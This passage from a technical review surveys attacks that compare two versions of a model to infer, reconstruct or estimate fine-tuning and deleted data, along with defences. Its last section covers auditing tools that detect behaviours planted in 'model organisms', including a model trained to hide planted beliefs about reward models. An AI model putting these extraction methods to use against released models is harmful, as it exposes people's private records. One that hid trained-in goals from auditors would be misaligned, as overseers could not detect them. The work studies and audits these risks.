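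Their main result, the rise in accuracy from 52% to 79% on images of clothing, depends on that assumption. It also uses whichever variant of the attack worked best, against a simple classifier trained on 1,000 images from the FMNIST collection and then updated with ten more. When the update contained 320 images, the attack using both versions was only 70% accurate. The accuracy of a simpler variant that used only the two errors ranged from 58% on shopping records to 72% on the clothing images, while basic attacks on the new version alone reached 50% to 53%. An attacker who named only the records she was surest of could be right much more often. In one test on the clothing images, 86% of the records she named were in the update set, and she found about a quarter of the set.

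To test whether an attacker can use a series of model versions to work out when a record was added, the researchers updated a classifier of animals and vehicles eight times, using 250 images each time. The attacker had to say whether an image was in any of the updates and, if so, which one. She was right 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. In a medical dataset, the date of the update might reveal roughly when someone fell ill.

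Jagielski and colleagues also raise an objection to the newsgroup experiments of 2020. A model updated with hockey messages will assign higher probability to hockey phrases, including ones that nobody in the newsgroup wrote. This may be ordinary learning about a new subject rather than a leak of anyone's messages. The objection doesn't apply to the canaries, because a model could hardly learn those exact sentences from anything else. To isolate leakage of real data, the researchers changed the kind of data between versions, then tested whether the attacker could tell the new training records from other records of the same new kind.

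A drastic change in the data made the attack easier. When the vehicles switched from aeroplanes to cars and the animals from cats to birds, accuracy rose from 56% for a slight shift in the mixture to 69% for the largest shift tested. In one variant, 98% of the records that the attacker identified as part of the update set were in it. When the switch was milder, from cars to trucks and from cats to dogs, accuracy fell from 69% to 56% as the shift grew. The researchers' explanation is that a model facing unfamiliar data has to fit the particular examples it gets. A public model trained for the first time on a company's internal email is probably closer to the drastic case.

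They also used the attack to audit training with differential privacy. At an ε of 1.1, where the theoretical limit is 75%, their attacker was right 63% of the time. Running the formula for that limit backwards gives

ε ≥ ln(0.63 / 0.37) ≈ 0.53,

so an honest statement of the privacy loss could not have been much below half the official figure. Allowing for sampling error, the measured lower limits were between a half and about a quarter of the official values when the developer updated only on new data. Audits of single models had typically found a fifth to a tenth, so the attack on a pair comes much closer to the worst case that the mathematics allows. When the developer updated on all the data, the audit detected no leak at all, though the researchers warn against taking this as proof of safety.

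Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2020) also went beyond membership with classifiers. In *Updates-Leak*, they gave two versions of a model the same inputs and trained a neural network to guess the data used in the update from the differences in output. For an update of one example, they inferred its label or reconstructed the example. For larger updates, they estimated the mix of labels and reconstructed sets of examples. The attacker needs data similar to the original training data to practise on their own models. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the reconstruction was designed for small updates made only with new data.

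For language models, the most effective membership test described here uses the base model as its reference. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) look only at the tokens in a passage where the fine-tuned model's first choice is wrong. Training on the passage still tends to raise the probability of the correct token at these positions. When the fine-tuned model's first choice is correct, the base model usually does well too, so comparing the two reveals little. At the positions with wrong first choices, they divide the total increase in log probability from the base model to the fine-tuned model by the total decrease. A high ratio suggests that the passage was in the training data.

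The test used 10,000 passages from the fine-tuning data and 10,000 others, each 128 tokens long. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the method identified 66.3% of the training passages while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The best earlier method found 17.5%. That method also compared the model with a reference, so the improvement comes from choosing where to look as well as from having a pair of models. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) gives some further support for using an earlier version as the reference, which worked better in its experiments than a separate model trained on a very large corpus.

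The results depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. On a collection of news articles, Ilić and colleagues identified 82.6% of the training passages after ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 and 1.5% after LoRA, hardly better than flagging passages at random. For the larger Llama-2 7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. The developer had not deliberately repeated any of these passages, although training went over the data up to three times. After ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset, an attacker who has the base model and a copy of a record can therefore confirm that nearly any record was in it.

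### Recovering text from logits

LoRA does not prevent reconstruction if the fine-tuning data repeats the same few facts. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) recovered exact names and numbers from LoRA fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, needs both models' logits but not their weights, and the attacker does not have to know the topic of the fine-tuning data.

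Chat models normally receive text in a format that marks it as a user's message, which steers them towards a helpful answer. The researchers leave out this format, so the model simply continues the text. They begin with nothing at all, or with "The", "In", "A" or "It", because the base model has no strong expectation of what follows and anything that fine-tuning has reinforced is more likely to come up. They then choose each token using a combination of the two models' probabilities:

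log p = (1 + β) log p_fine-tuned − β log p_base + constant.

With β at 1, the default, each token's weight is its fine-tuned probability squared, divided by its base probability. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "committee" a probability of 2% and "first" 10%, while the base model gives them 0.1% and 10%. The weights are then 0.4 and 0.1, so "committee" goes from a fifth as likely as "first" to four times as likely. Kocher and colleagues use a similar subtraction of logits to find characteristic tokens, whereas here it produces whole passages.

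To avoid nonsense, the method drops any token less than a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's most likely token. This would probably exclude the takeover target in the email example, since a name with a probability of 0.2% is dropped whenever another word has a probability above 2%. The default settings therefore favour content that fine-tuning has made prominent. A rare secret is easier to find with the relative differential score and a good guess at the words before it.

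The researchers tested the method on five sets of invented facts, about cake baking, a drug approval, comments in computer code, a vote on abortion in Kansas, and Roman concrete. Others had already fine-tuned four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each set separately, using many AI-written documents. For each of the twenty fine-tuned models, the researchers generated fifty passages, had a language model summarise them, and had a model grade the summary from 1 to 5 against the facts. A grade of 4 required at least two specific details, and a 5 required at least five.

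Sixteen of the twenty averaged 4 or more. An earlier method that reads the models' internal calculations averaged 2.42 and typically identified the general subject but few details. The new method did worst on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, where it averaged 3.49, though different settings raised that to 4.36.

Access to the base model helped, but the fine-tuned model alone revealed part of the leak. With the best settings tested, the fine-tuned version of the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, scored 3.71 alone and 4.49 with the base model. For Qwen3-32B, the scores were 3.13 and 4.36. Withdrawing the base model would therefore not have concealed these fine-tunes, though it would have removed much of the detail.

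The passages also repeatedly mentioned a fictional "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", whom nobody had meant to teach the models about. She was a baking researcher in one fine-tune and a drug regulator in another, because the AI that wrote the training documents had reused the name across unrelated subjects. For four of the five subjects, the name appears in between 25% and 56% of the documents. For the fifth, cake baking, it appears in only 0.5% of the documents but in 49% of the recovered passages. Frequent content is thus likely to surface, but an attacker can't infer from the passages how often it occurred in the data.

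The researchers then tested ten versions of a small Llama model fine-tuned on existing collections of reasoning problems. They recovered the kind of task, the format of the questions and some made-up words from the examples, with top grades for all four single collections without written-out reasoning. The grades measured whether they had identified the type of data, not how many problems they had reconstructed. They acknowledge that the method still needs a systematic test on naturally occurring text. The method also does not work if the provider returns only the most likely tokens, which rules it out for most commercial models.

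### Working from the weights

If an attacker has both versions' weights, the direction of the difference between them indicates which data could have produced it. She can score any candidate document *x* by how far a step on it would have moved the old weights towards the new ones:

score(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ_old) · (θ_new − θ_old).

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to assemble a substitute for the fine-tuning data. Its method, SELECT, starts with a large pool of public text. If the fine-tuned model is a classifier, it labels the text. SELECT then calculates the slope of the error for each document, using only the model's last layer and compressing the result to save memory. The slopes change during training, and the versions between the old and new models aren't available, so SELECT approximates them by blending the old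 and new weights in different proportions. It then chooses documents one at a time so that their combined effect on the weights is close to the actual change. Simply taking the highest-scoring documents works badly because they tend to be near-copies of one another.

To judge the selection, they trained a fresh copy of the base model on it. In one test, they had fine-tuned GPT-2 medium to sort news stories into four topics. Training on 1,000 passages chosen from 10,000 Wikipedia passages gave 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. The method did much less well on reviews labelled positive or negative, reaching 64%, compared with 55% for random passages and 81% for the real data.

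The experiments also included Llama-3.2 models fine-tuned on general web text, evaluated by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the 3-billion-parameter model, SELECT reduced perplexity from 3.31 with random text to 2.30, close to the 2.01 with the real data. For the 1-billion-parameter model, SELECT reached 2.61, but choosing documents by perplexity alone reached 2.63, so using the weight difference added almost nothing.

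The selected text was a good substitute for the real training data, but the attack did not reconstruct that data. By the researchers' measures of vocabulary and meaning, the selected text was only slightly closer to the real data than random text was, and for the Llama models the difference was negligible. The attack would mainly harm a company that wants to keep a valuable dataset to itself, since a competitor could train a similar model without it. The risk to individuals is greater if the attacker's pool contains the real data, perhaps because it has leaked. The larger the share of real data in the pool, the closer the selection came to it, and the researchers conclude that an attacker may be able to locate genuine records this way. They assume that the attacker knows roughly how the developer ran the training, though using the wrong optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) reduced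 the quality only a little.

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try to estimate only the proportions in which the developer mixed several kinds of data. They also blend the old and new weights, at fifteen points between the two. At each point, they take 2,500 labelled examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data and measure how strongly each would push the model towards its final state. They average these measurements by category to produce a table showing which kinds of data best explain the change. A simple formula can convert this table into proportions, but a small neural network trained to do so on other fine-tunes with known proportions gives a better estimate.

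The experiments used BERT and the smallest GPT-2, both several years old. Each fine-tune used 5,000 examples from three to ten categories, such as news topics or star ratings. The neural network's estimate of each category's share of the examples was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Assuming that all categories had equal shares would have been off by 15.4 points.

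Using the models' weights gave only moderately better estimates than using their outputs. For comparison, the researchers ran a simple membership test that needs no weights. They measured how much the error on each example had fallen between the two versions, then counted the apparent members in each category. The resulting estimates were off by 6.3 points for BERT, compared with 8.6 for the simple formula, and by 14.1 points for GPT-2. The attacker must also know the data's source and categories and have labelled samples from it, so the method could check a suspicion about a company's data mix but would not reveal data the attacker did not already suspect. Nobody has shown that the method works for large models that go through several stages of training.

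### Repeated data and forgetting

Most of the successful reconstructions involve text that the developer repeated. The canaries appeared at least five times each, the Turkish sentence six times, and the invented facts repeatedly in documents written to teach them. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) measured the effect of repetition directly in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* They attacked one model at a time, so their figures measure how much training data can be extracted from a fine-tuned model without comparing it with its base.

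One experiment used three sizes of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, fine-tuned on 20,000 Java files. Each model received the beginning of a passage from those files, and the passage counted as completed if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Given 100-token prompts, the smallest model completed 4.9% of the passages that appeared once in the files, 23.7% of those that appeared twice, 45.1% of those that appeared three times, and 63.1% of those that appeared more than three times.

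Not all of this is leakage from the fine-tuning, because Java code is repetitive and the base model could already complete 26.3% of the most repeated passages. For passages that appeared once, fine-tuning added only about 2.5 percentage points in the smallest model and 5.2 in the largest. Fine-tuning added most in the largest model for all but the most repeated passages, so the researchers' conclusion that smaller models are more vulnerable holds only for the most repeated ones.

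Removing duplicates before fine-tuning would therefore make verbatim extraction much harder. It would help less against membership inference, which succeeded on text that was not deliberately repeated, and it would not hide a topic that many different documents share. Replies that quote earlier emails also repeat their text, so a company's correspondence may contain far more repetition than one would expect from the number of separate messages.

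Fine-tuning also makes older data harder to extract. Salerno and colleagues ran the same test on code from StarCoder2's original training data, using passages that appeared there more than three times. With 250 tokens of prompt, the largest model completed 54.9% of them before fine-tuning and 23.5% afterwards. Most of the drop came in the first pass through the new data, and further passes made little difference. The drop was largest for licence notices. The smallest model completed 69% of these before fine-tuning and 6% afterwards, while it retained more of the lists and tables of data.

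This forgetting may be partly reversible, since *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) reports that, in experiments on six models, further fine-tuning increased the recovery of private data. Forgetting also doesn't protect the people in the original data while the base model remains available, because an attacker can use that older version, where more than half of the tested passages were still extractable.

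## Experiments: what deleting data gives away

Suppose the newcomer who earns 200,150 leaves the company and asks it to remove her salary from its published statistics. The company agrees, and the mean falls from 50,150 back to 50,000. Anyone who kept the earlier figure can work out her pay by the same subtraction as when she joined. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar calculation to explain the paradox that removing a person's data and releasing the new model can expose that person to anyone who kept the old one.

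### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning produces the model that the developer would have had without the deleted data. The simplest way is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data. A method called SISA takes less computation. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their predictions, so a deletion requires retraining only one small model. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) explains that approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to get close to the same result. One common method, gradient ascent, shifts the weights in the direction that increases the error on the deleted data.

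Exact unlearning, which researchers often call the gold standard, guarantees only that the new version is free of the deleted record's influence. The old version still carries that influence. Exact unlearning removes little else, so a cleaner deletion means that more of the difference between the two versions comes from the deleted record.

### Telling which record is gone

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure this leak, in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. Their attacker has a record and sees the probabilities both versions of a classifier give for it. She wants to know whether the developer deleted the record or never had it. She trains an imitation of the classifier on similar data, deletes records from that data one at a time, retrains after each deletion, and notes how the predictions for the deleted record change. She then trains another classifier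 to recognise such changes.

The attack's score is how often it ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the data, so guessing scores 0.5. On a decision tree that predicts income, membership inference on the old version alone scored 0.50, while the attack on both versions scored 0.88. Using both versions raised the score from 0.49 to 0.98 for a logistic regression on another dataset, and from 0.63 to 0.88 for a large image classifier. For a small classifier trained on handwritten digits, the score rose only from 0.50 to 0.51.

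The attack that compares two versions worked even on the decision tree and the logistic regression, which were almost as accurate on new records as on their training data. Developers might have thought these models safe, because ordinary membership inference depends on a gap between those two accuracies. The attack also worked when the attacker built her imitation model with a different dataset and a different type of model. It was weaker against SISA, where combining several models dilutes the influence of any one record, and when the developer had deleted other records between the two versions.

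Gao and colleagues define deletion inference as a game. The attacker sees two training records and queries the model. The developer then deletes one at random and retrains the model. The attacker queries the new version and guesses which record was deleted. In their attack, the attacker picks the record on which the model's error rose more, which requires no imitation models.

This should work if training finds the lowest possible total error. The new version then fits the remaining records at least as well as the old one did, because it no longer has to fit the deleted record. The error on the deleted record must rise by at least as much as the total error on the remaining records falls. Otherwise the new version would have a lower total error on the full dataset than the old one, which already had the lowest possible.

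The attacker was right 99.8% of the time against linear regression on two small datasets, of house prices and diabetes patients, and every time against decision trees. Against small neural networks, she was right 54% to 93% of the time across six datasets.

### Recovering the deleted record

In deletion reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the deleted record itself from the two versions. Gao and colleagues show this most clearly with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Deleting an example can change the label only for inputs that were closest to it. The attacker sends many images to both versions, keeps those whose label changed, and reconstructs the deleted image by giving each pixel the colour it has in most of those images.

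They tried this on handwritten symbols from 30 languages, with the language as the label. They reconstructed 40 of 100 deleted symbols. The classifier labeled 35 of these 40 images correctly, but only one of the images from a similar attack on the old version alone. They also recovered deleted sentences from very simple language models that predict each word from the previous one or two. The attacker lists the word sequences that became less likely and joins the ones that overlap.

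Linear regression gives away even more. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, assume that the attacker has the weights of both versions and that the developer fully retrained the model after deleting one record. Let **x** be the list of features in that record, *y* the value the model was meant to predict for it, and β₊ and β₋ the weights with and without it. Let *C* be the matrix that holds, for every pair of features, the sum of their products over the original data. The weights with the smallest squared error satisfy

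C β₊ = Σᵢ yᵢ **x**ᵢ.

Deleting the record takes its own products out of both sides:

(C − **xx**ᵀ) β₋ = Σᵢ yᵢ **x**ᵢ − y **x**.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

C (β₊ − β₋) = (y − **x**·β₋) **x**.

The bracket on the right is a single number, the new version's error on the deleted record. Multiplying the change in the weights by *C* therefore gives a scaled copy of the deleted record. Linear models usually include a constant feature that equals 1 for every record, so the attacker can recover **x** by dividing this copy by its entry for that feature.

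Suppose a clinic predicts the length of a hospital stay from the number of earlier admissions. Three patients with one, two and three earlier admissions stayed for two, three and four days. With a fourth patient in the data, the model is

days = 2.5 × admissions − 1.75,

and after that patient's deletion it is

days = 1 × admissions + 1.

The weights differ by 1.5 and −2.75. For the original four patients, *C* has the rows (50, 12) and (12, 4), so the multiplication gives

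50 × 1.5 − 12 × 2.75 = 42 and 12 × 1.5 − 4 × 2.75 = 7.

Dividing 42 by 7 shows that the deleted patient had six earlier admissions. The new model predicts a stay of seven days for such a patient and its error is seven days, so the patient stayed for 14 days.

A real attacker doesn't know *C*, but she can estimate it from other people's records of the same kind. Bertran and colleagues did this with income data from the 2018 American Community Survey and recovered the deleted records almost perfectly in all three states they tested. The models explained only about 30% of the variation in income, and a leading membership inference attack on a single version did little better than guessing. People in the data therefore faced little privacy risk from the model until they asked to have their records deleted.

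The result is exact only for linear regression. For other models, the researchers replace *C* with an estimate of how the error curves around the old weights, which gives approximate reconstructions. In logistic regression, many of these were still close to the deleted records. If the developer deletes several records together, the same calculation yields a mixture of them. There is also some evidence from image models. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports reconstructions of deleted chest X-rays, scored by similarity to the originals on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They scored 0.90 when the attack used both versions of the model and 0.50 when it used only the old one.

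### Deleted text in language models

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, extended the attack to language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B on a dataset, then fine-tuned fresh copies of both base models without a randomly chosen tenth of the data. The attacker has the logits of both versions and knows how each deleted passage begins.

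They treat deletion as fine-tuning in reverse. If someone trained the new version on the deleted text, it would move back towards the old one. The old version's predictions should then be roughly a blend of the new version's predictions and those of an imaginary model *q* that has learned only the deleted text:

p_old ∝ p_new^(1−λ) · q^λ.

Solving for *q* gives

log q = log p_new + w (log p_old − log p_new) + constant, with w = 1/λ.

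The attacker generates the passage by repeatedly choosing the most likely next token under *q*, with *w* set to 2 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama2-7B. When *w* is 2, the formula is the one Brzozowski and colleagues use by default to recover fine-tuning data, with the old version in place of the fine-tuned one. It favours tokens that became much less likely after the deletion, even if they were not the old version's first choice. The attack also filters out unlikely tokens, but far less strictly, excluding only those less than a hundred-thousandth as likely as the old version's first choice.

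The datasets were BBC news articles from the MUSE benchmark, biographies of fictional authors from TOFU, and sentences from biology papers in WMDP, a benchmark better known for testing the unlearning of hazardous topics. The attacker knew the first half of each news or biology passage, or the question about each author. The table shows how often she recovered the rest of the passage or the answer in full.

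| Dataset | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Biographies | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Another experiment used 1,000 artificial medical records, 100 of which were deleted. An attacker who knew a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit recovered none of the deleted records in full from the new version, 14% from the old version and 21% from both together. Deletion therefore protected these patients well from an attacker who had only the new version, but it exposed more of their records to one who had also kept the old version.

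The number of deleted passages made little difference to the results. The amount of training mattered more. The longer the old version had trained on the text, the more it revealed by itself and the less the new version added.

Approximate unlearning weakened this attack, but mostly by damaging the model. On the biographies, the attacker's success with Phi-1.5 was 7.3% after plain gradient ascent, barely above the 7.0% from using the old version alone. Gradient ascent had made the new version so much worse at everything else that comparing it with the old one turned up many irrelevant differences.

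An attacker with both sets of weights can do far better. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and approximate unlearning changes the rows for the tokens in the text it processes. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that shortlists the tokens whose rows changed and assembles them into sentences that are fluent under the old version and much less likely under the new one. The attacker doesn't need to know how any passage begins. With Llama2-7B, the attack recovered between 90% and 96% of the deleted biographies in full, depending on which of six unlearning methods the developer had used. With two smaller models, it recovered between 65% and 79%. Full retraining would probably make the shortlist useless, because it changes the rows of nearly all common tokens.

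### People who did not ask for deletion

Deletions can also expose people who remain in the data. Chen and colleagues found only a small effect, with scores below 0.6 for the remaining records, but their attacker did not choose which records the developer deleted. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) suggests that an attacker could choose other records for deletion to make one person's membership easier to infer.

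Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for certain tasks that are safe without deletions, perfect retraining lets an attacker who controls a handful of records reconstruct almost the entire dataset by asking for those records to be deleted. They propose a new security definition that protects the remaining people and still allows basic uses such as sums. Nobody has yet shown an attack this strong on a language model.

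### Defences and their costs

In tests by Chen and colleagues, revealing only the probability of the classifier's top answer hardly weakened the attack on logistic regression, which scored about 0.95, down from 0.97. Temperature scaling, which makes the probabilities less extreme, lowered the score to between 0.61 and 0.65. Revealing the answer without any probability lowered it to about 0.55, but hid the model's confidence from every user. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a later attack that works without probabilities by adding noise to both versions' queries and observing how much it takes to change their answers.

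Differential privacy reduced the attack on logistic regression to about 0.52 at an ε of 4.64, and to the level of guessing at an ε of 0.7. It is also the only one of these defences backed by a proof. Gao and colleagues show that a strong enough guarantee prevents every deletion inference attack. However, differential privacy also makes models less accurate. Wu and colleagues added noise to each training step of a language model, without calculating a formal guarantee. Enough noise to cancel most of the attack's advantage left the model barely better on the remaining data than the base model, which had never been trained on that data.

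They also tried to hide the deletion by adding unrelated text to the retraining data. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as had been deleted more than doubled the computation required and only slightly reduced the extraction rate, which remained well above the rate for the old version alone. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had found the same with canaries.

In *CRFU*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a defence specifically for deletion. They train an image classifier in two parts. The first compresses each image into a short summary that keeps little beyond what the second needs to predict the label. To delete an image, they adjust both parts so that the summary holds even less about it. With the strongest compression tested, the membership score on a set of small colour photographs fell from 0.82 to 0.57, while accuracy fell from 84.75% to 82.95%. On handwritten digits, the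 error of reconstructed images almost tripled, while accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

The researchers deleted only nine images in those tests. When they deleted 6% of the photographs, using hardly any compression, accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 86.7% after retraining. The deletion took less than a second, while retraining took almost nine minutes. The developer also has to build the original model this way, so the method can't protect people whose data is in an ordinary model that has already been released.

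### Who has both versions

Few attackers may ever hold both versions of a model. Wu and colleagues accept that this limits their attack, and the later version of their paper, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, restricts the claim to cases where both models' logits are exposed. The limitation is greatest when a provider replaces a hosted model in place, because an attacker who arrives afterwards has only the new version. Wu and colleagues recovered at most 1.3% of the deleted passages from the new version alone.

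Earlier customers are better placed to attack because they may have saved the old version's answers. Chen and colleagues point out that their attack can use stored answers, and one set of probabilities for the right record is enough. Extracting text is harder because, although an attacker could reuse logits saved from an earlier attempt, these cover only the text she generated then. Once the combined prediction departs from that text, she needs logits from the old version that she never collected. Attackers can also query the old version while a provider runs both side by side, and insiders or thieves may get it even after it is withdrawn, since providers commonly keep old versions for audits and in case they need to undo an update.

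Some approximate methods leak information even when the attacker has no access to the old version. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that unlearning leaves detectable traces in a language model's behaviour. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, attacked models trained to refuse questions about the deleted data. By asking questions about many possible subjects, they identified the deleted subject every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the deleted questions. The attack required the rest of the training data, but only ordinary access to the new version. It revealed what the developer wanted the model to forget, though not necessarily the answers to the deleted questions.

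The reply does not hold for published weights, because anyone may have a copy of the old version. How much harm the second release adds then depends on how much the first already revealed. The old Llama2-7B alone yielded 38.4% of the deleted news passages, and adding the new version raised this by only about five percentage points. The old linear regression revealed almost nothing about any one person, but adding the new version made the deleted record almost fully recoverable. A deletion may therefore be riskiest for the people about whom the old version revealed the least.

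## Experiments: detecting planted changes in behaviour

Anyone with the original text can check whether an attacker has recovered a deleted record, but a change in behaviour is harder to check because nobody has a complete list of what training did to a model. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a model, then test whether an investigator, usually an AI agent, can identify it by comparing the model with its base. They call the altered versions "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

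The tools are meant for auditors, but since outsiders could use them as well, their successes are some evidence that safety updates leak.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) tested 33 altered models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on invented facts, about subjects such as cake baking and Roman concrete, that were later used in the text-recovery experiments. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which made them behave badly on other subjects too. Another six were trained to play a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word. The last was trained only on sequences of numbers, but it acquired a preference for cats because the model that generated the numbers had one.

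### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces an activation for every token, a list of often thousands of numbers that the next layer works from. Minder and colleagues' method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares the activations of two models on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They ran both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary passages and recorded the activations *h* at the middle layer. For each position *j*, they averaged the difference:

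δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ).

This average strongly reflected the subject of the fine-tuning. It would have revealed little about cakes, for example, if fine-tuning on cake recipes had affected the model only when cakes came up. The researchers interpreted the average in two ways. One was to translate it into tokens. The simplest method, the logit lens, treats δ as if it were the model's final activation and computes which tokens it favours. A more elaborate method, Patchscope, inserts δ while the model reads a prompt that repeats words, and records what the model predicts next. Depending on the model, between 20% and 80% of the top twenty Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

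The other way was steering, which means adding a multiple of δ to the activations while the model answers an unrelated question. When the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model trained on risky financial advice started promoting high-growth stocks.

They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. Another model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5, where a 2 generally meant it had identified the broad subject or type of behaviour. The agent got at least a 2 for 91% of the altered models and at least a 4 for 30%. An agent that could only prompt the models got at least a 2 for 39% and at least a 4 for 1%, even with fifty prompts. Access to the activations therefore made the agent much better at identifying the broad subject, but it still usually missed the details.

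The researchers suspect that the lens works so well because of overfitting. All the documents in a narrow dataset share a subject, so the model can reduce its error by always leaning towards that subject. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the base model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tried, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

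Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. Even one ordinary document for every ten about the invented facts weakened it substantially, and with equal numbers the agent no longer averaged above 2. However, this was partly because the models, especially the Llama model, also learned the invented facts less well.

### Counting changes in the logits

Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues published in August 2026, can pick up much fainter changes and needs only the logits. They run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary passages, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position they compute, for every token *v* in the vocabulary,

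Δ(v) = logit_fine-tuned(v) − logit_base(v),

and keep the 100 tokens with the largest increases. They then count how often each token makes this list. Like the name of the takeover target in the email example, a token can stand out without ever being likely, as long as its logit is among those that rise most at many positions.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on a small Qwen model fine-tuned on the false baking facts. They varied the training mix from no ordinary documents to two for each baking document. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its tokens described the fine-tuning better. The comparison covered only one model and one subject, and it used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope. Still, it shows that mixing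 in ordinary data can prevent one tool from detecting a subject that another tool still detects.

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model was then trained further to hide the beliefs. In an earlier auditing exercise on a model with the same beliefs, some teams failed to uncover them after tens of hours of work.

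Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The top four words were all forms of "AI", the theme the beliefs shared, while "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth. The words it found depended on the choice of text. Multilingual passages produced colour words, which matched a belief that reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers that mention a colour, and school mathematics problems produced "odds".

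Kocher and colleagues matched these words to beliefs they already knew. An auditor without the list might guess something from "chocolate", but would be unlikely to guess from "population" that reward models give higher scores to answers that put a country's population in brackets. The result is therefore best read as a count of useful leads, which an auditor would still have to follow up by questioning the model.

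### Separating shared features from new ones

A crosscoder breaks the activations of two models into separate features and estimates which features each model has. It extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of features and describes each activation as a combination of just a few. The crosscoder learns one list for both models, but gives each feature *i* a separate direction in each model, **b**ᵢ in the base and **f**ᵢ in the fine-tune. The lengths of the two directions indicate where the feature belongs:

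Rᵢ = ‖**b**ᵢ‖ / (‖**b**ᵢ‖ + ‖**f**ᵢ‖).

A value near 0 indicates that only the fine-tuned model has the feature, a value near 1 that only the base model has it, and a value near 0.5 that both have it.

Standard crosscoders often miss narrow changes because they are trained to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible with a limited number of features, and a rare change contributes little to the total error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models. It reserves 80% of the features for predicting this difference and excludes the shared features from the prediction. It also adds each model's answers to 100,000 prompts to the training text, so that the text includes more passages on which the models diverge.

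They tested the method on ten altered models of the same four types that Minder and colleagues had used. For each model, they took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version and checked whether strengthening or weakening them changed its behaviour. They report that the method reliably found features behind the planted behaviour and did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens. In the model with false beliefs about the Kansas abortion vote, one feature responded to "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". By default, they trained the crosscoder partly on the fine-tuning data, which an outsider would not have, but leaving that data out made no qualitative difference. The method also used about 200 million tokens, whereas the lens needs 50,000 from each model to compute its averages.

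Some of the features that look new may come from the crosscoder itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites two such errors that Minder and colleagues had identified. In complete shrinkage, the penalty that keeps the number of active features low shrinks a shared feature's direction to zero in one model, so the feature appears to belong only to the other. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder learns the same concept separately for each model, so each copy appears to belong to only one model. Kassem and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, which makes these errors less likely.

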